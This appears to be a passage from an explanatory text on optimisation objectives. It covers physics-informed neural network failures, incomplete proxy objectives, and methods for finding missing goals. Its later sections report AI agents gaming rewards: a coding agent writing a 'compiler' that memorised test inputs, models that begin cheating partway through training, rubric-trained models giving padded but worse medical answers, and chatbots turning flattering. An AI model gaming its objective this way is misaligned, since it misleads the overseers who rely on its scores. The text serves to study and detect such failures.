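One explanation is that the terms of the total have very different scales. Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks on an equation for the second derivative of u, whose solution was u = sin(15πx). Differentiating this wave twice multiplies it by about 2,200, so an error of the same shape counts about five million times as much in the squared equation term as it would in a squared term that compares values directly. Their physics-informed network failed, but the same network learned the wave when trained directly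 on its values. It also succeeded, with a relative error of about 1%, when they treated the boundary conditions as constraints using the augmented Lagrangian method. *Energy-Guided Learning for Heat Equation with Noisy Source* (2026) also attributes a failure to an imbalance between terms. Its network concentrated on the starting temperatures and missed how they changed afterwards.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) argues that training fails because the equation term makes the loss surface (the total loss as a function of the network's parameters) too rugged for the optimiser. In the paper's convection tests, the relative error was close to 100% for speeds above 10, and adjusting the coefficient on the equation error did not solve the problem. Training the same network at a low speed first and then raising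 the speed in stages reduced the relative error at a speed of β = 30 from 90% to 2%, which shows that the network was able to represent the answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FP64 is All You Need* that the cause is limited numerical precision. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while 64-bit numbers hold about sixteen. The usual optimiser for PINNs stops when its steps become very small, and rounding in 32-bit numbers makes it stop too early. At β = 50, training with 32-bit numbers failed from all 2,000 random starting points. Switching to 64-bit numbers cut the average relative error from 69% to 0.6%.

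Xu and colleagues also took a network that had failed, switched it to 64-bit numbers and continued training. The loss fell slightly and the error in the solution fell steeply. The loss didn't have to rise on the way, which is evidence against a barrier between the failed solution and the right one.

The fourth explanation is overfitting, where a model fits its training data but not new data. In a PINN, the training data are the sample points. Andersen and Matsubara (2026) argue in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* that overfitting is the main cause of the standard failures, as it was for the weight on a spring.

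### The evidence from fresh points

Andersen and Matsubara trained a PINN on the convection equation at β = 50, using 32-bit numbers and a grid of 400 sample points. They then calculated the same loss on 10,000 random points not used in training and a denser set of points for the initial and boundary conditions. The training loss fell smoothly to about 0.1, but the loss on these new points stayed large. Where the equation error was high, it dipped at the sample points and rose between them.

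Andersen and Matsubara found the same pattern in the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string, even with 64-bit numbers. Xu and colleagues had solved this equation on a grid of 10,201 points. Andersen and Matsubara's network failed on a grid of 144 points until they added a regulariser, a term that discourages overfitting. It penalises the slope of every error term at the sample points, much like the gradient penalty from 2021. With it, the average relative error was 0.04%, compared with 0.8% for Xu and colleagues, who used about 70 times as many grid points.

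Regularisation worked for the convection equation even with 32-bit numbers. Andersen and Matsubara also tried two common regularisers that penalise large network parameters. Both closed the gap between the training loss and the loss on fresh points, but one made the network so hard to train that its solution was still poor. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if both losses are low.

These experiments are strong evidence that overfitting happens, but not that it is the only cause. The failed convection run stopped at a training loss of about 0.1, whereas the same design with 64-bit numbers and the regulariser reached about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with the same number of sample points. A much lower loss was possible, so the search had also stalled. The regulariser also changes the loss surface, so its success doesn't prove which problem it fixed. The wave-equation runs with 144 and 10,201 points used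 different networks, so the number of points may not explain all of the difference in their results.

Andersen and Matsubara themselves describe a different kind of failure on one standard test, the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. The training loss and the loss on fresh points stayed close together, and both stopped improving. Switching to 64-bit numbers fixed this without a regulariser. Later in that run, the loss on fresh points began to rise, so there was some overfitting once the search was working.

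Morrow and colleagues found a problem that better precision did not fix. They modelled sound waves at 475 kilohertz in molten metal and gave the networks 136 values of the solution. Five standard designs typically failed to recover the pattern, even with 64-bit numbers and an improved optimiser, while a shallow network built from polynomials reached a relative error of around 1%. This fits the view that deep networks create loss surfaces that are hard to search. However, the shallow network was not enough on its own for the faster vibrations of a beam, which also required 64-bit numbers and the improved optimiser.

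### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the training:

| Explanation | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of unequal scale | Plot each term, then change the coefficients or build the starting condition into the network | The neglected term improves, and the solution improves with it |
| Hard loss surface | Train the same network on easier versions of the problem first | The total on the original sample points ends lower than before |
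| Limited precision | Continue the failed run with 64-bit numbers | The total starts falling again and the solution improves |
| Overfitting | Calculate the loss on fresh points, then train with more sample points | The loss is low at the sample points and high elsewhere, and more points close the gap |

The designer should first calculate the loss on fresh points, because this requires no retraining, and then change one thing at a time. Adding sample points is a clearer test of overfitting than adding a regulariser, because it does not change the form of the objective.

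The failure may have more than one cause, even for the same equation. On the convection equation at β = 50, Xu and colleagues fixed it on a dense grid by raising the precision, while Andersen and Matsubara fixed it on a sparse grid by regularising, without raising the precision.

### When fresh points are not enough

A low equation error on fresh points shows that the network nearly satisfies the equation, but its solution can still be badly wrong. Suppose the equation is u' = 10u and the network's equation error is 0.001 at every moment. If it starts at exactly the right value, its error after one unit of time is 0.0001 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 2.2. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) derives a guaranteed limit on the solution's error by multiplying the errors in the equation, the boundary conditions and the starting conditions by constants specific to the equation. In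 this example, the constant for the equation error would be about 2,200.

Errors near the start can be especially damaging. *CI-PINN* (2026) reports a test in which the equation error of a standard PINN peaked near the starting time and then fell, but the error in the solution stayed large. A network that has departed from the true solution can follow the equation closely from then on and still give wrong values.

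Some equations also have many false solutions with almost no equation error. Suppose the slope of u must be 1 or −1 everywhere, and u must be zero at x = 0 and x = 1. The intended solution is the distance to the nearer end, which rises to 0.5 in the middle. A zigzag with ten teeth also meets the conditions except at its corners, but it never rises above 0.05. Random points almost never land on a corner, and a network can round the corners over arbitrarily narrow intervals.

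Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, studied an equation of this kind, from a game in which a pursuer chases an evader. They drew new sample points at every training step, so there was no fixed set to overfit. One standard design still learned a false, folded solution in all 30 runs. In the simplest version of the game, its loss on separate validation points was typically about 0.00015, but its answer was within 5% of the true value in only 44% of the situations tested. Two designs given the distance between the players as an input were right in 57 of 60 runs.

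Jimenez and colleagues then used a test that doesn't require the true answer. The correct solution of their equation can have sharp peaks but no sharp valleys, and the same is true of the zigzag example. To look for valleys, one calculates

u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)

for a small distance h. With h = 0.01, this is 0.02 at the bottom of a valley in the zigzag, −0.02 at a peak and zero on a straight stretch. Their version of this test detected the folded solutions that the loss had missed.

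Testing on fresh points doesn't help either if the equation itself is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) altered the parameters of three fluid-flow equations before training. The resulting networks matched or beat the training loss of networks with the correct parameters, but their solutions differed by up to 71%. Measuring the error on fresh points with the same altered equation would have missed the problem.

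An independent check should therefore start from a written statement of the problem, not from the training code. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) applies such a check to a problem about an electrode in heart tissue. A separate program takes the voltages from any solver and calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on the electrical impedance, whose true value is about 93.95 ohms.

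One solver, written by a language model, left every voltage it was supposed to calculate at zero. Its answer was too small by a factor of 1.5 million, yet it converged as the grid became finer, which engineers often take as a sign that a solver is working. From those voltages, the checker could establish only that the impedance was between about 0.00006 and 93.98 ohms, so it classed the answer as unsupported. Dovelos also put five different one-line bugs into a correct solver, making five faulty versions. All five passed the test with finer grids and failed the checker, including one whose answer was off by only 0.2%.

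The checker also found large errors in a neural network that looked accurate by the measure used in training. On one test, the network's median voltage error was 0.36 millivolts, with the electrode at 1 volt. But across the tests within its training range, the impedance calculated from its voltages was 98–99% too low. Impedance depends on how voltage changes between neighbouring points, and some points were less than 10 nanometres apart, so small voltage errors produced very large false slopes.

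Even this checker isn't completely independent. Dovelos points out that it uses the same rules as his solver to identify boundary points, so a mistake in those rules would affect both.

### Measuring the penalty again

The same procedure applies to penalties outside physics:

1. Before training, set aside cases that the optimiser will never use, and choose them in a different way from the training cases. If training uses a regular grid, for example, use random points.
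2. After training, calculate the penalty on both sets with the same formula, leaving out any regulariser. Look at the worst values as well as the average, because a low average can hide local violations, a common failure according to *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026).
3. Measure the requirement with an independent instrument, such as another sensor, a conventional solver or an inspector working from the written requirement.
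4. Compare the results. If the penalty is high on both sets, the search may have stalled or the coefficient may be too low. If it is low on the training cases and high on the fresh ones, train on more cases or add a regulariser. If it is low on both but the independent instrument finds violations, change how the penalty is measured.

For the warehouse robot in the previous section, the fresh cases could be new arrangements of shelves, and the independent instrument could be an inspector looking for dents. Suppose the robot's sensor records no collisions in either the old or the new arrangements, but the inspector finds 12 new dents. The sensor is probably missing collisions, so training in more arrangements would not solve the problem. A penalty on detected violations can reach zero while violations remain.

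The more fresh cases the check uses, the rarer the violations it can find. If 5% of cases violate the requirement, a random sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of containing no violations. If only 0.1% do, that chance is about 90%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 cases.

Fresh cases also become less reliable as a test once they are used to choose between models. If a designer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest penalty on the fresh cases, that low penalty may be partly luck, so the final measurement needs a new set. The lowest penalty can also point to the wrong version. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that a lower equation error can go with a worse solution. It is therefore safer to use the independent instrument to choose between versions and to reserve some cases for a final check.

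## Looking for goals that the objective leaves out

The checks so far all start from something the designer wrote down, such as a term, a limit or a requirement, so they can miss a goal that the designer left out. The railway's objective, for example, leaves out overcrowding, and no measurement of its two terms would reveal that.

An optimiser can also make a goal worse if the objective leaves it out. If that goal competes with the terms in the objective for money, time or space, the optimiser can improve its total by taking resources away from it.

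### A model with uncounted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers, called attributes. A person's true utility depends on all of them, but the person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some. The model makes these assumptions:

1. More of any attribute raises true utility, and more of any counted attribute raises the proxy.
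2. There is a fixed stock of resources, and more of any attribute always uses more of it.
3. Every attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
4. True utility, the proxy and the use of resources all change continuously, without jumps.
5. The machine keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the best possible value.

The theorem implies that if the machine settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a counted attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not yet reached its best value.

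Suppose the railway has 12 million euros to divide between running trains, keeping them punctual and providing seats. If it spends a, b and c million on these, its passengers' utility is √a + √b + √c, so each extra million spent on any one of them does less good than the one before. The proxy is √a + √b, which leaves out seats. At the start, the railway spends 3 million on each of the three and leaves 3 million unspent.

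| Spending on running, punctuality and seats | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 (start) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 (best for the proxy) | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 4, 4, 4 (best for passengers) | 4.00 | 6.00 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, because the railway is spending idle money. After that, every extra euro comes out of the budget for seats. Taking away the first two million lowers true utility by 0.28, and the last million lowers it by 0.79. The passengers end up worse off than they were at the start, although the proxy has improved at every step.

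Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.07 of each attribute it includes and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and true utility eventually fell below its starting value each time.

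The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, that cutting any attribute frees resources for the others. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) made a similar point about the assumptions that more of an attribute always means more utility and more cost. In practice, an uncounted attribute may support a counted one. A railway that stops maintaining its tracks will soon have late trains, so optimising for punctuality favours keeping up some maintenance. Designers should therefore look first for goals that compete with the counted terms for resources.

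### When maximising a proxy is bad

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, uses the same model to examine this argument:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all uncounted attributes to their floors.
2. It is bad if all uncounted attributes are at their floors.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes the first premise, but the second has to be defended separately. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x and y can add up to at most 5. A unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and counts the same towards that limit, so the best choice is to have no x. Maximising the proxy therefore also maximises true utility.

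Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the second premise with a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that if we ignore the floors, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. They prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level if the floor of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough.

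Neth objects that the real floor may not be that low. Suppose x is happiness, y is beauty, true utility is x + y and the proxy is x. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. If both start at 2, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25, even though it removes all beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

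Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, is the condition that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one uncounted attribute is above its floor. When this holds, the state that is best by the proxy can't also be best by true utility. The railway meets this condition because the best plan for its passengers spends 4 million on seats.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds when some uncounted attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The railway meets this condition too, because its starting utility is 5.20 and no plan without spending on seats has a utility above 4.90. But if it had started with only 2 million on each, its starting utility would have been 4.24, and maximising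 the proxy would have helped its passengers.

The strong conclusion therefore depends on how good things are at the start. Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This is convincing for a service that works reasonably well, but less so for one that is failing at everything. Both conditions also need the optimisation to run to its end, and Neth acknowledges that we can't tell from the theorem how long that takes.

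### The case for proxies

Measuring everything that matters can take more resources than it is worth. Neth compares the value of those resources with the true utility lost by maximising the proxy. In the railway example, the loss is 6.00 − 4.90 = 1.10. If measuring and maximising true utility would take resources worth 2 units, the proxy is the better choice.

Stopping optimization early can give a much better result from the same proxy. If the railway stopped once it had spent its idle money, its passengers' utility would be 5.97, almost the maximum. Neth recommends a similar approach called "chill optimization", in which the designer uses the best proxy available, stops when things start getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but Neth admits that even this is hard, because harm may appear late or have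 another cause.

Some theoretical work supports limited optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy carrying only that much improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that errors in a proxy can even be useful, because scoring mediocre answers too low can steer a language model away from them and speed up real improvement.

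A designer may also leave goals out on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with business contracts, which are often incomplete because nobody can foresee everything or because the parties plan to renegotiate when they know more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, which in the railway example keeps 3 million for seats and gives a utility of 5.97. Or the designer could keep changing the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that combining the two reaches the best possible state. However, a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a machine required to hold everything constant would have to keep cutting a growing tree. That reviewer and Neth also object that choosing the right proxy at each moment requires knowing the true utility function, which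 the designer lacks.

### Stronger agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when agents get better at maximising a faulty reward. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxies, each paired with a true reward that the agent never saw. The faults were of three kinds:

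| Fault | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right terms | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different quantities stand in for the goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement covers too little | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues studied two proxies that each left out a goal. Their COVID-19 proxy counted public health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions. Their diabetes proxy counted the patient's medical risk but not the cost of treatment.

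Pan and colleagues made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In the harmful cases, larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

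One of the sudden changes happened on a motorway where the agent controlled a car trying to join from a side road. Smaller networks let the car join, which briefly slowed the traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped it on the side road instead. Suppose nine cars are already on the motorway and letting the tenth join slows everyone from 25 to 20 metres per second. The average speed, which is the proxy, is then 20. If the tenth car stops, the average is (9 × 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5, so the proxy is higher even though that car never reaches its destination.

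When Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, proxy rewards with the wrong weights did harm in only one of four cases. But in Riverraid, longer training lowered the true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. In theory, even a small error can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which slightly rewarding a state that is useful only as a means makes the best policy stay in that state forever and never pursue the goal.

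Another Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Most of the more capable agents flew better and also scored more points, the true reward. But some found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting, the same trivial solution as the boat that never leaves the starting line.

Choosing a proxy that correlates well with the true reward does not reliably prevent this problem. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their tests, even where training lowered the true reward. Their results also show that a proxy can look sound with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. They tested only nine proxies, all deliberately faulty, so we can't use their results to estimate how often ordinary objectives fail.

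### What newer work has confirmed and revised

Research on language models partly supports the link between capability and gaming. In the comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning for reasoning increased specification gaming by an average of 301% in coding tests and 43% in other tests. Letting a model reason for longer had a weak effect, which varied in direction from test to test.

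*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern among coding agents. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the task, from 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines to 100 points on those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

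These results are compatible with Pan's. A good program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so a better programmer can pass both. But on the simulated motorway, the highest average speed required leaving a car stranded, so a better optimiser did more harm. The gap in *SpecBench* also includes honest mistakes, which weaker models probably make more often.

Newer experiments have also found abrupt changes during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to solve programming problems first tried to cheat and failed, then solved problems honestly from about step 10, and began cheating successfully from about step 25. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each of two models. A designer who stopped checking at step 20 would have missed the successful cheating. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when a model will reach the point of cheating in at least half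 of its attempts. In its coding tests, a higher initial rate of cheating did not necessarily lead to that point sooner.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations and penalised agents for moving away from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Agents improved the true reward in every environment tested when the penalty compared the situations that the agent's policy and the base policy reached, not just the actions they chose. A flawed proxy can therefore still help if the optimiser stays close to behaviour for which the proxy was a good guide to the true reward.

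The clearest recent examples of missing terms come from models trained to satisfy a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions while another model checked each answer against a rubric. Even with a strong checker, AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

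*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

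Because the score was a weighted sum, an answer could make up for missing the crucial advice by including easy remarks. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Missing terms may explain part of the remaining loss. Their full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit, which amounts to adding a missing term. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

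### Finding the missing term

An easy way to look for missing goals before training is to damage a good result in a way that any sensible person would mind and see whether the total gets worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the ordinary reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. This test can find only the kinds of damage that someone thinks to try.

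**Inspecting samples of behaviour.** After training, the designer should watch or read complete episodes, some chosen at random and some with the best total scores. For example, anyone watching a motorway would notice a stopped car, even if it barely affected the average speed. It helps to have an observer who doesn't know the objective and is asked only what looks wrong.

Inspection can miss rare behaviour and harm that appears after the episode ends. It can also miss why a model behaves well. Çağatan and Zhao found that some apparently safe behaviour in their tests came from a model misunderstanding the task, so that behaviour may stop once the model understands.

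**Comparing with an unoptimised baseline.** The baseline can be one of the reference solutions described earlier, such as the model before training. The designer should compare costs, complaints, length, side effects and anything else that is easy to record, even if it seems irrelevant. A large change in a quantity that is not in the objective is a reason to investigate, though it may turn out to be harmless.

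Software can suggest what to compare. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a program that proposes plain-language descriptions of how a changed model differs from the original, then tests them. The researchers gave one copy of a model 36 artificial personalities in turn. On average, 34.6 of the program's 35 descriptions of each personality passed the test, but real side effects may be much subtler than a planted personality. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't reveal differences that the outputs don't show, and that people still need to check the important findings.

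Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. One detector distinguished harmful agents from acceptable ones 88% of the time in the COVID-19 simulation but only 57% of the time in one traffic test, where guessing would give 50%. An agent can differ from the trusted agent because it is better, and if the trusted agent already neglects a goal, comparing other agents with it won't reveal the neglect.

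Judges who compare both results without seeing the objective can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. A designer can't tell from such a split which model is better, but can use it to decide where to ask human experts.

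**The people affected can point out missing goals.** A patient who pays for insulin could have told the designer of the diabetes proxy that cost matters, and passengers could have mentioned seats. Showing people two actual results and asking which they prefer and why is better than asking for a list of goals, because many people notice what they care about only when it is missing.

Their overall preferences can also reveal a missing term that they don't name. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*) looked for qualities that influence overall judgements of answers but are missing from the rubric, and added them to the reward. In chat, science and medicine, this generally gave better answers than training on a single reward or simply combining several.

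People can't report harm they don't notice, such as extra carbon emissions from cars that keep accelerating, and they may approve of things that are bad for them. Neth gives the example of chatbots that become flattering because users like flattery. A survey of train passengers also misses people who couldn't get on, or who gave up on the railway and now drive, so the designer has to look for them separately.
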